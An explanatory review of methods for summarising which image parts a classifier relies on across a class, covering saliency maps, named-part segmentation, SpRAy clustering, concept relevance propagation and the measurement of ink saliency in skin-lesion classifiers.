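# Summarising which parts of images a classifier relies on across a class

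## Heatmaps, segments and concepts: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog. A classifier may correctly identify almost every Chihuahua in a large set of dog photographs, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it relied on the eyes, the ears, the shape of the head, or the sofas that small dogs often sit on. Researchers have had tools for investigating this in a single photograph for more than a decade. Newer methods combine the results from hundreds of photographs, part by part, to show what the classifier uses for the breed as a whole. For instance, in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) ranked twelve named parts of Chihuahuas by their influence on one well-known network and found that the eyes had the most influence.

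A neural network classifier computes one number per class, the class score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ and image $I$. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods usually work on the score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains why when describing how to generate artificial images that maximise a class score. The probability of "Chihuahua" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, even if the picture contains no new evidence for a Chihuahua.

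### How a saliency map gets its scores

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives every pixel of one image a score for its influence on the classifier's output. Researchers call these scores attributions. The simplest recipe, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to deep networks, starts from a classifier that just multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like that simple, but close to any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

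$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels), and one backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method but warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

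Noise is the lesser problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it gets there at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient map gives no credit to the only pixel there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual image $x$:

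$$\mathrm{IG}_p(x) = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-pixel network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the integral, one half, by the distance, 2, gives the pixel a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further up in the network, on feature maps. These are small grids, produced by the inner layers of a convolutional network, that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it into one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. On a picture of a boxer dog beside a tiger cat, the map for "boxer" covers the dog and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, while an earlier gradient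 method gave almost the same picture for both. The maps are coarse. In the paper's networks they had 14 by 14 cells, so in many photographs both eyes of a small dog would fit into one or two cells.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through the layers to the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with relevance 3 whose inputs contributed 4, 4 and −2 passes back 2, 2 and −1. Negative pixel scores count as evidence against the class.

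Deep Taylor decomposition is a closely related method. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its slopes at a reference point. Explaining a whole network with a single expansion requires an image very similar to the original but with a class score of zero, such as the same street with the building blurred out. Such images are hard to find. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) instead use a separate, easier expansion for each neuron and pass the results down layer by layer. Under the rules they derive, no pixel gets a negative score.

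### Completeness

A saliency method is complete if the pixel scores sum to the model's output:

$$f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x).$$

Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law, and Montavon and colleagues call a map that obeys it "conservative". Integrated Gradients satisfies a version in which the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline image. The output for a black baseline is usually close to zero, so the sum is close to $F(x)$. Neither plain gradient maps nor Grad-CAM maps are complete.

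Completeness is attractive to anyone who wants to add up pixel scores for each part of an image. If the class score is 12 and the pixels of the ears add up to 3, the ears received a quarter of the score. But the property constrains only the total. Montavon and colleagues point out that a method could satisfy it by spreading the output evenly over all pixels or by assigning all of it to the first pixel of every image, neither of which would explain the classification.

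There is also no easy experiment to show which complete method puts the scores in the right place. If a map highlights the grass behind a dog, the classifier may be using the grass, or the method may have misplaced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the two, so they relied on axioms instead. The same doubt applies to any summary over a class, and averaging removes it only where the misplaced scores fall at random.

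### Segments, with and without names

Hinns and Martens point out that a saliency map shows which pixels matter but not what they depict. To get from pixels to parts, one has to divide the image into segments, which are regions marked out by masks. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image.

The older kind of segment is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Superpixels have no names, and patch 17 may be an ear in one photograph and a piece of carpet in the next. A researcher can therefore add up the attributions inside a patch but cannot combine them across photographs. The first Segment Anything Model (SAM) drew much better outlines, but the mask it produced from a click or a box also came without a category.

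Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a Meta model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. The model estimates how likely the object is to be in the image and multiplies each candidate mask's score by that estimate. With a list of words (eye, ear, nose, paw), a researcher can get masks with the same names in every photograph of a breed. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that this takes a separate query for each word on each image.

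SAM 3's labels are less reliable than its outlines. *TAG* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar material, SAM 3 typically errs by outlining the whole object cleanly but labelling it as a neighbouring category. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026), SAM 3 accepted bare class names but returned no masks on any tested image when the prompt began "a photo of a". Some phrases are ambiguous, and Carion and colleagues give the example of whether a "mirror" includes its frame.

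Parts are what matter here, and small parts are harder still. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) found that the prompts "iris" and "sclera" produced nothing on eye images recorded in a laboratory and with head-worn equipment. Those images are unusual, and a dog's ear is an easier target than an iris. But *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) also found that an older model, trained specifically on object parts, misnamed the parts of kinds of object absent from its training data.

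These errors carry over into any summary that uses the masks. If the segmentation model misses an ear, the classifier may seem to have ignored it, and if a mask has the wrong name, the summary attributes the classifier's reliance to the wrong part.

### Concepts, shortcuts and explanations of different reach

A concept is a visual feature that recurs across images and that people can recognise as one thing, such as a body part, a texture or a watermark. The left ear in one photograph is a segment, while "ears" is a concept. A concept-level summary groups influence by concept, wherever the concept appears in each image, whereas a pixel-position analysis groups it by location in the frame. If a dog is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, a concept-level summary groups the influence of its eyes together, but a pixel-position analysis splits it between two locations.

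Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation, such as a saliency map, concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes a whole model or class. Hinns and Martens use "semi-global" for what lies between, an explanation of a group of images built up from local ones. They argue that methods which produce global explanations directly tend to miss behaviour that occurs only occasionally. The boundary between semi-global and global is loose, since *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also builds on local explanations but calls its result "global". Its method takes part names from a similar-looking image that people have already annotated, then searches for a short list of part-based explanations that covers the model's predictions on the entire dataset.

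People usually want such summaries because they suspect a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The standard example is a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures in one benchmark. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, review many more, including chest X-ray classifiers that picked up which hospital an image came from. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression. They note that ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same tags and scanner marks.

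A classifier relies on a concept if changing the concept, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the classifier's output. The concept can be a genuine feature of the class, such as ears, or a shortcut, such as a watermark. A classifier may or may not rely on a shortcut that is present in its data.

### Present, highlighted, needed

Writing about classifiers often confuses three claims: that a part is present in the images, that it receives high attribution, and that the prediction depends on it (reliance).

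Whether a part is present in a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier. Nearly every picture of a Chihuahua's face contains a nose. A summary method that scores parts higher for appearing often will therefore rank common parts above rare ones, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

The difference between attribution and dependence is less obvious, but a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows it. The score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ can stand for the evidence from the eyes and $x_2$ for the evidence from the ears. If the eyes supply 1 and the ears 3, against a baseline of 0 for both, the score is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the eyes and nothing to the ears, because the eyes have the smaller value at every point along the path. Shapley–Shubik, a method with roots in economics, gives each a half. Both attributions are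 complete. Yet erasing the ears, so that $x_2$ falls to 0, also reduces the score to 0, so the prediction depends entirely on a part to which Integrated Gradients assigned nothing.

Attributions can also credit a part that makes no difference when erased alone. If the score is the larger of the two inputs and both equal 1, erasing either one leaves the score at 1. The attributions must still add up to 1, so at least one input gets credit.

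High attribution is a reason to test whether a classifier depends on a part of an image, but establishing dependence requires changing the part and running the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus did an early version of this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered portions of an image and observed the classifier's output. A more careful version uses a counterfactual, an edited image that the classifier assigns to a different class from the original. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the edited image, such as a dog with a grey square over its face, resembles nothing in the training data. A good edit therefore removes the part but leaves a believable photograph.

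### Why nobody can just read the heatmaps

Someone who patiently studies many heatmaps will probably notice a feature that matters in most images of a class, but may miss a rare one. Suppose a watermark sways the classifier in 3 per cent of the photographs of a class, and someone studies fifty heatmaps chosen at random. There is about a 22 per cent chance that none of the fifty contains the watermark, and about a 55 per cent chance that at most one does. A single odd heatmap looks like noise, which is common in saliency maps.

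The real chance of missing the watermark is higher. Hinns and Martens cite evidence that explanations may not show a shortcut every time, even when a model consistently exploits it. If the heatmap highlights the watermark in only half of the affected images, the chance of seeing no sign of it in fifty images rises to about 47 per cent. Checking accuracy doesn't help much either, since a feature confined to 3 per cent of the images can change at most 3 per cent of the answers.

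Collecting the scores by concept makes a watermark much more likely to be noticed. A thousand photographs would contain about thirty watermarks, and a table with a row for "watermark" groups their scores whichever corner each one is in, provided that someone thought to prompt the segmentation model for watermarks.

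## Horse photographs with a source tag: summaries by pixel position

Averaging a thousand heatmaps pixel by pixel is the obvious way to summarise them, but the result may not show which parts of an object the classifier uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with ships. On single photographs, a neural network's heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third. The average of the heatmaps correctly highlights the centre of the image, because photographers tend to put the ship there.

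### Columns and pixels

Averaging explanation scores across predictions works for tabular data. Suppose a bank has a classifier for loan applications, and an explanation method scores the influence of income, age and existing debt on each decision. Income is in the same column for every applicant, so the mean of that column's scores is the average influence of income. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes this averaging as a simple way to get from explanations of single predictions to an explanation of the whole model.

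Unlike a column in a table, a pixel position can represent different things in different photographs. The pixel 60 rows down and 40 across may show an eye in one photograph and grass in the next, so its average score mixes the influence of both.

Averaging heatmaps by pixel position can be badly misleading, as this invented example shows. Suppose 100 photographs of horses each have the horse's head in the centre and a small tag in one corner, with 25 photographs per corner. In every heatmap, the tag scores 1.0, the head 0.5 and everything else 0. Each corner contains the tag in only a quarter of the photographs, so its average score is (25 × 1.0 + 75 × 0) / 100 = 0.25.

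| | Averaged by pixel position | Averaged by name |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.25 in each of the four corners | 1.0 |
| Head | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tag had twice the influence of the head in every photograph, but the averaged map makes the head look twice as important as any corner. The four corner values still add up to the tag's full influence (4 × 0.25 = 1.0). However, the map doesn't show that all four corners contained the same tag, so a reader would need to know that already to add them together.

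The problem gets worse with more possible positions. A tag that appears equally often in $k$ places averages $1/k$ in each, so a watermark that can land anywhere is hard to distinguish from the background. The average falls further when fewer photographs have a tag. If only one photograph in five had one, each corner would average 0.05, while the average by name, taken over the photographs that contain a tag, would still be 1.0.

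### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

In Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), Lapuschkin and colleagues sort the heatmaps of a class into groups of similar ones instead of averaging them, so that a person has to look at only a few groups.

It first computes a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for every image of the class. It then shrinks all the maps to the same small size and shape, which speeds up the comparison by leaving fewer numbers to compare. Each map is now a short list of scores, one for each cell of a coarse grid, and the same entry always stands for the same part of the frame.

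The grouping itself uses spectral clustering, a standard technique that links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the total link strength of each map. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

known as the normalised graph Laplacian. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. In the invented example, suppose every map has a link of strength 1 to each of the 25 maps with the tag in the same corner (itself included) and no link to any other map. Then the eigenvalue 0 occurs four times and the eigenvalue 1 occurs 96 times, which gives four groups.

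Real heatmaps in different groups usually have weak links between them, so the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. The analyst sorts the eigenvalues in increasing order and looks for a large jump from one to the next, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters. A large eigengap also suggests that the classifier handles some of the class's images in a distinctly different way, so that class deserves a closer look.

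An optional last step, t-SNE, plots the maps as points in two dimensions, with similar maps close together. It helps people see the clusters but isn't used to find them.

Someone has to look at the heatmaps in each SpRAy cluster and work out what they have in common, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated. They apply it to heatmaps rather than photographs. Clustering the photographs would group them by what they show, whether or not it influenced the classifier.

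### The tag on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses the statistics of many small image patches into one long vector and applies a simple rule to it. The other was a deep neural network trained first on other images and then on PASCAL VOC. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses and on other classes.

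In the neural network's heatmaps, the horse and rider had the highest relevance. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for certain horse photographs instead showed relevance concentrated in the lower left corner, on a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses. Nobody had noticed it, since people rarely look through a whole dataset of that size.

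Individual heatmaps were enough to expose the tag in this case. SpRAy then showed how it fitted into the classifier's treatment of horses as a whole. The horse heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four clusters, which Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted as four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
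- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

Clusters of heatmaps show only attributions, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to test whether the classifiers relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

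By the definition of reliance used here, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The drop after cutting could in principle have come from damage to the picture rather than loss of the tag, but the neural network was almost unaffected by the same damaged pictures. Damage alone is also unlikely to make a classifier label a car as a horse, as happened with the other edit.

The Ferrari shows that the tag can outweigh a car, though not how often it would. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, give a formula that would answer this. Let $X^-$ be a set of pictures without the tag and let $h(x)$ be picture $x$ with the tag added. The sensitivity of a classifier $f$ to the tag is the average change in its output:

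$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x)\rVert.$$

The neural network's insensitivity to the tag doesn't extend to all neural networks. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) and its follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), repeated the horse experiment with Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The method draws many sets of weights, computes an LRP map for each, and takes a low percentile of the scores at each pixel. A pixel that is bright at the 5th percentile is bright in about 95 per cent of the draws. *How Much Can I Trust You?* trained a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC 2007 and found that the tag in the lower left corner of a horse photograph was still bright at that level. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* also reports high relevance in 95 per cent of the sampled maps for the tag, and for the rider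 in another photograph. The tag's high score is therefore consistent across sets of weights, but it is still only an attribution.

### One tag, two clusters

SpRAy found the same tag twice, once in portrait photographs and once in landscape ones. This may be because resizing heatmaps of both formats to the same shape stretches them differently, so a tag in the lower left corner covers different grid cells and the rest of the picture shifts too.

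The invented example shows how strongly position can affect the grouping. We can describe each heatmap by five numbers, the scores of the four corners and of the head. A photograph with the tag in the top left is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), and one with the tag in the top right is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0.5). The distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A photograph with no tag is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), at a distance of 1 from either. A tagged photograph is therefore more similar, by pixel position, to an untagged one than to a photograph with the same tag in another corner.

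Hinns and Martens (2024) tested this by placing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in four different corners of the image and applying SpRAy. In the resulting t-SNE plot, the images were grouped by corner rather than by the shape of the digit. This isn't surprising, because heatmaps of digits in different corners have hardly any bright pixels in common. The evidence is also only a scatter plot, with no measurement of the grouping. Still, it confirms that position can override shape even when only shape distinguishes the classes.

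Hinns and Martens (2025) expect that if a shortcut such as a watermark appeared in different places, SpRAy would return a separate cluster for each place rather than a single cluster for the watermark.

Anyone who looked at the two tag clusters for horses could see that they showed the same thing, so splitting a mark across clusters does not necessarily hide it. The same would be true of four clusters for a mark that appears in four corners. The bigger problem is that splitting makes each cluster smaller. If 30 photographs in a class of 1,000 have a watermark, spread evenly over the four corners, each corner has seven or eight of them, perhaps too few to produce a visible eigengap. A watermark that can fall anywhere in the frame may not form a cluster at all.

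### Where position is the right unit

The neural network that had passed the horse test also used a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the software pads photographs that aren't square. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky at the edges, so their padding was mostly uniform blue.

SpRAy produced large eigengaps for the class "aeroplane", and one group of heatmaps had high relevance along the padded borders. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how the software padded the images, the network's output changed strongly, which showed that it relied on the padding. People had missed this earlier when they went through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand.

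A summary by named parts might well have missed the padding too. Someone listing the likely parts of an aeroplane photograph would write down wings, tail, engines and sky, but probably not padding, and a segmentation model would probably count plain blue padding as sky. The padding differs from the sky in its position. It always runs along the border, so the heatmaps line up and SpRAy can group them.

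Medical images often line up in a similar way. Patients take a set pose for a standard chest X-ray, so the lungs are in roughly the same part of every frame and an average by pixel position is easy to read. Relevance in the middle of each half of the image falls mostly on lung, while a bright patch in an upper corner falls on something else, such as a marker that a hospital adds to its films. Pathak and colleagues describe work in which LRP and related methods gave high scores to areas outside the lungs, and masking those areas improved the detection of COVID-19. The alignment is only approximate, since people differ in size and don't all stand straight, so an outline of the lungs is more exact than a fixed region of the frame. For a marker in a fixed corner, though, summarising by position works as well as summarising by named part.

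Video games are an even clearer case, and Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed two with LRP. In Atari Pinball, the flippers are always at the same place on the screen. After long training of a game-playing network, the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches, with none on the flippers. The network scored without using them by nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely.

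Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, is different, because the ball and the paddle move. A fixed region of the screen would catch the ball in some frames and miss it in others. For this game Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the relevance of each object instead:

$$\text{relative relevance of an object} = \frac{\text{mean relevance of the object's pixels}}{\text{mean relevance of all pixels in the frame}}.$$

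They followed this ratio for the ball, the paddle and the tunnels through the bricks over six training runs. Early in training, the network was learning to control the ball. The paddle gained relevance as the network learned to aim, and finally relevance moved to the corners of the playing field, where skilled players dig tunnels. The paper that introduced SpRAy therefore also contains a summary by object, which is effectively a concept-level summary, though it isn't called one. This summary was easy to make because the game program draws every object, so each object's pixels are simple to identify.

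A summary by name can also include position. In an experiment with planted watermarks, Hinns and Martens recorded which corner each watermark was in, along with its name, so that they could check whether some corners mattered more than others. Names can't be recovered from an averaged heatmap.

### Clustering the inner layers

The Berlin research groups that developed LRP and SpRAy have done much of the work on a remedy. They start from the fact that LRP gives scores for a network's inner layers as well as for the pixels. In a convolutional network, an inner layer consists of channels, each of which applies the same filter at every position and records the results in its own feature map. A channel that responds to a tag will therefore respond to it in any corner.

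Anders and colleagues took up this idea when they extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes. That is too many classes for checking eigenvalues by hand, so they computed a separability score for each class. The score compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several clusterings. A high score means that the heatmaps fall into clearly distinct groups.

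To check the ranking, they searched by hand for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good sign of a shortcut candidate, though candidates also turned up occasionally among the lowest-scoring classes. They found a watermark on images of garbage trucks, for example, and a cluster of images showing stoles on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequin's head. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre of the image and one in Latin letters at the lower right.

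SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that a classifier uses even when objects are in the same position in every image. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the images of one digit. They then coloured every test image to see which networks had learned the colour as a shortcut. SpRAy separated coloured from uncoloured images for most of the networks that had. But the network with coloured eights had a fairly strong tendency to label other coloured digits as eights, and its separability score was close to zero. MNIST digits are always centred, so position can't explain this failure.

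They then repeated the ImageNet analysis on relevance in the inner layers. Their reasoning was that deeper layers must represent a concept in a way that depends less and less on how it happens to appear in the image. For three classes, they compared the separability scores layer by layer:

- For "laptop", the score was highest at the input, where the most distinct cluster showed the same laptop from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid.
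- "Mountain bike" also had its highest score at the input, and the cluster responsible had a grey border and a watermark.
- "Swimming trunks" separated best at layer 4 of the network.

The first two results are consistent with the input layer working well for features in a fixed place. The third suggests that some groups show up more clearly in inner layers. But none of these classes contains a known tag that moves from corner to corner, so the comparison doesn't show whether inner layers would bring such tags together. They may not, because a feature map is a small grid, and clustering its cells one by one still compares positions, only more coarsely.

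### Adding up each channel

The dependence on position disappears from the score only when the relevance of a channel is added up over its whole grid. If $R_{c,u,v}$ is the relevance of channel $c$ at row $u$ and column $v$, the total is

$$\nu_c = \sum_{u,v} R_{c,u,v}.$$

In the invented example, suppose one channel responds to the tag and another to the head. Every tagged photograph then has the totals (1.0, 0.5), whichever corner the tag is in. The distance between two tagged photographs falls from 1.41 to 0, while an untagged photograph, at (0, 0.5), is still 1 away from them. Spectral clustering would put all 100 tagged photographs into one group. The digit test would be a good way to try this on a real network, since adding up each channel should group the sevens from all four corners together.

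A list of totals doesn't show what each channel responds to. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, helps by producing a heatmap for a single channel. It runs LRP backwards from the class score but, at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every other channel to zero. An ordinary heatmap of a horse photograph shows the head and the tag together, while CRP can show the pixels behind the "tag" channel separately from those behind the "head" channel. Each map takes one backward pass.

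CRP therefore ignores position when comparing images but keeps it within each image, where it is useful. For simplicity, Achtibat and colleagues assume that each channel represents exactly one concept, but a channel may respond to several unrelated things or detect one thing in combination with other channels.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turned the channel totals into a summary of a whole class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations, computes the totals for every training image of the class and scales them so that their absolute values add up to one. It then describes the resulting cloud of points as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions,

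$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of distribution $i$, $\mu_i$ its centre and $\Sigma_i$ its spread. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of arriving at the class. For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts have more or less relevance than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, for example, the water had unusually high relevance and the red colour unusually low.

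For "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. Anders and colleagues had already found a Chinese watermark in this class with ordinary heatmaps, so this find doesn't show any advantage of channels over pixels. Better evidence comes from a group of outliers in the class, photographs of cats in cartons, in which features of the cats increased the network's confidence in "carton". Cats sit in a box in many different positions, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would probably not have grouped these photographs together. When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, the cat photographs got their own.

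Dreyer and colleagues also measured how well the channel totals separate different ways of predicting. They mixed images from eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and checked how often the method assigned an image to the right class. It was right for 56, 67 and 71 per cent of images in three networks when it used LRP relevance, and for 28, 40 and 36 per cent when it used each channel's strongest activation. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Relevance therefore carries much more information about the class than the presence of a feature does.

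It is less clear whether the highly ranked channels are the ones the network relies on. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in order of their relevance to the nearest prototype, the class score fell only a little more than when they went by the strongest activation. On their scale, the effect was 12.2 against 11.9 for VGG16, and 7.4 against 6.3 for EfficientNet, a more recent network. Switching off a channel also can't replace editing a watermark out of a photograph, because the channel may respond to other things as well.

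Rare features are still hard to summarise. Dreyer and colleagues warn that their estimates of spread become unstable with few images. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so fully describing the spread of one distribution takes more than 130,000 numbers, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images from which to estimate them. Thirty watermarked photographs are probably too few to produce a reliable prototype of their own.

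CRP also produces too many maps to look at. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) count about 8,000 for one image in ResNet-34, a medium-sized network. They condense these into ten maps per image, but then face the original problem again because birds appear in different places in different photographs. They argue that comparing across images requires removing the spatial information, so they describe each condensed map by its similarity to the individual neurons' maps for the same photograph. Condensed maps from different photographs then count as similar if they resemble the maps of the same neurons. This way, maps of a white wing patch can fall into one cluster whichever way the bird is facing.

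For five bird species with 60 photographs each, this gave at most seven clusters per species. Kondapaneni and colleagues judged the maps by their overlap with features they had outlined by hand, following an ornithologists' identification guide. This tests whether the maps match what experts look for. If the network relied on something else, an accurate map would score badly.

In January 2026, Pathak and colleagues still listed SpRAy among the main tools for detecting shortcuts, but said it was limited by needing a lot of data and a lot of computation. They were more critical of newer methods that look for unusual clusters without labels, which they said lack validation and raise many false alarms.

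Grouping attributions by segment name, as Hinns and Martens did in 2025, makes position irrelevant without any assumption about channels. But a feature without an outline is hard to name in advance. Dreyer and colleagues found that blur was such a feature for the class "Windsor tie". Many of the class's training images had a low resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with ties. It had a channel for blur, even though blur has no fixed position or segment mask, and it labelled a blurred photograph from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie.

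## Ink on skin photographs: measuring the influence of one known feature

Doctors often mark biopsy sites with ink, which then shows up in photographs of the skin. A classifier that diagnoses skin lesions should ignore the ink. Unlike blur, ink has a clear outline, so a researcher can mask it and average its attributions over a whole dataset, wherever it falls in each photograph. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) did this in *Global Saliency* to measure how strongly classifiers respond to ink. Hinns and Martens later applied the same average to many named parts at once.

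### Three networks, three amounts of bias

Pfau and colleagues collected 12,563 photographs of skin lesions with diagnoses confirmed in the laboratory. Ink was common in every class, but not equally common:

| Diagnosis | Photographs with ink |
|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Other | 66% |
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 58% |
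| Nevus (ordinary mole) | 48% |

A network trained on these photographs could therefore learn something about the diagnosis from the ink. To remove this link between ink and diagnosis, the researchers built a rebalanced training set with all the inked photographs of each class and half as many without ink, so that ink appeared in about two thirds of every class. Another training set contained only the 8,319 inked photographs. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on each of the three sets.

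The networks performed almost the same in ordinary testing. Their areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were 0.757, 0.746 and 0.753. But the biased network did slightly worse on photographs with ink (0.744) than on those without (0.773), while the rebalanced network did equally well on both.

The ink masks came from BiSeNet, a segmentation network. It was trained on 300 masks generated by simple rules based on hue and brightness, with a person choosing the best of three versions for each photograph. A manual review suggested that BiSeNet matched human quality on about 95 per cent of images, but there were no hand-drawn masks to measure this against.

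### Two ways to score the ink

Let $A$ be the set of ink pixels in image $x$, and $R_p(x)$ the saliency score of pixel $p$. The mean saliency of the ink is

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} R_p(x).$$

Averaging $m(x)$ over a set of images gives the global saliency of ink, either for one diagnosis or for the whole dataset.

The alternative counts how many of the most salient pixels are ink. If $P$ is the set of most salient pixels in the image, the score is

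$$n(x) = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|}.$$

Pfau and colleagues used the top 2 per cent of pixels, or about 1,000 in a 224 by 224 image. If 300 of these are ink, $n(x)$ is 0.3.

### When the values are comparable

The ink's mean saliency score can be misleading if saliency maps have different scales. If two photographs have identical maps, except that every score in one is ten times as high, the ink's mean score is also ten times as high in that map, but the ink's share of the total saliency is the same in both.

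A complete method avoids this because it ties each image's total to the network's output, here its confidence in the predicted class. But the mean still depends on the ink's area. If the ink received 0.3 out of a confidence of 0.9, its mean would be 0.0003 over 1,000 ink pixels and 0.0001 over 3,000. A thin pen line can therefore have a high mean and a small total.

The top-pixel count uses only the ranking of pixels within an image, so it doesn't require completeness. But it also depends on how much of the image the ink covers. If ink covers 30 per cent of a photograph, randomly scattered top pixels would score about 0.3.

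Pfau and colleagues tried both scores with two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and competitive gradient ⊙ input. The latter multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient and makes the classes compete for the pixel. Grad-CAM isn't complete, but earlier work had suggested that competitive gradient ⊙ input is complete in practice.

Comparing different networks was harder. If a method is complete, two networks with the same spread of confidence should have the same spread of total saliency. The confidences of the rebalanced and ink-only networks did not differ significantly (P = 0.67), but their saliency values under the competitive method did (P < 0.0001). This suggests that the method was only roughly complete on these networks.

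They concluded that each network's values must be normalised separately. For the main comparison, they subtracted the mean score of all pixels in all images and divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 means that the ink pixels score, on average, half a standard deviation above that mean. These values can show which diagnoses have the most salient ink in each network, but normalisation removes any difference between networks in the overall size of the scores.

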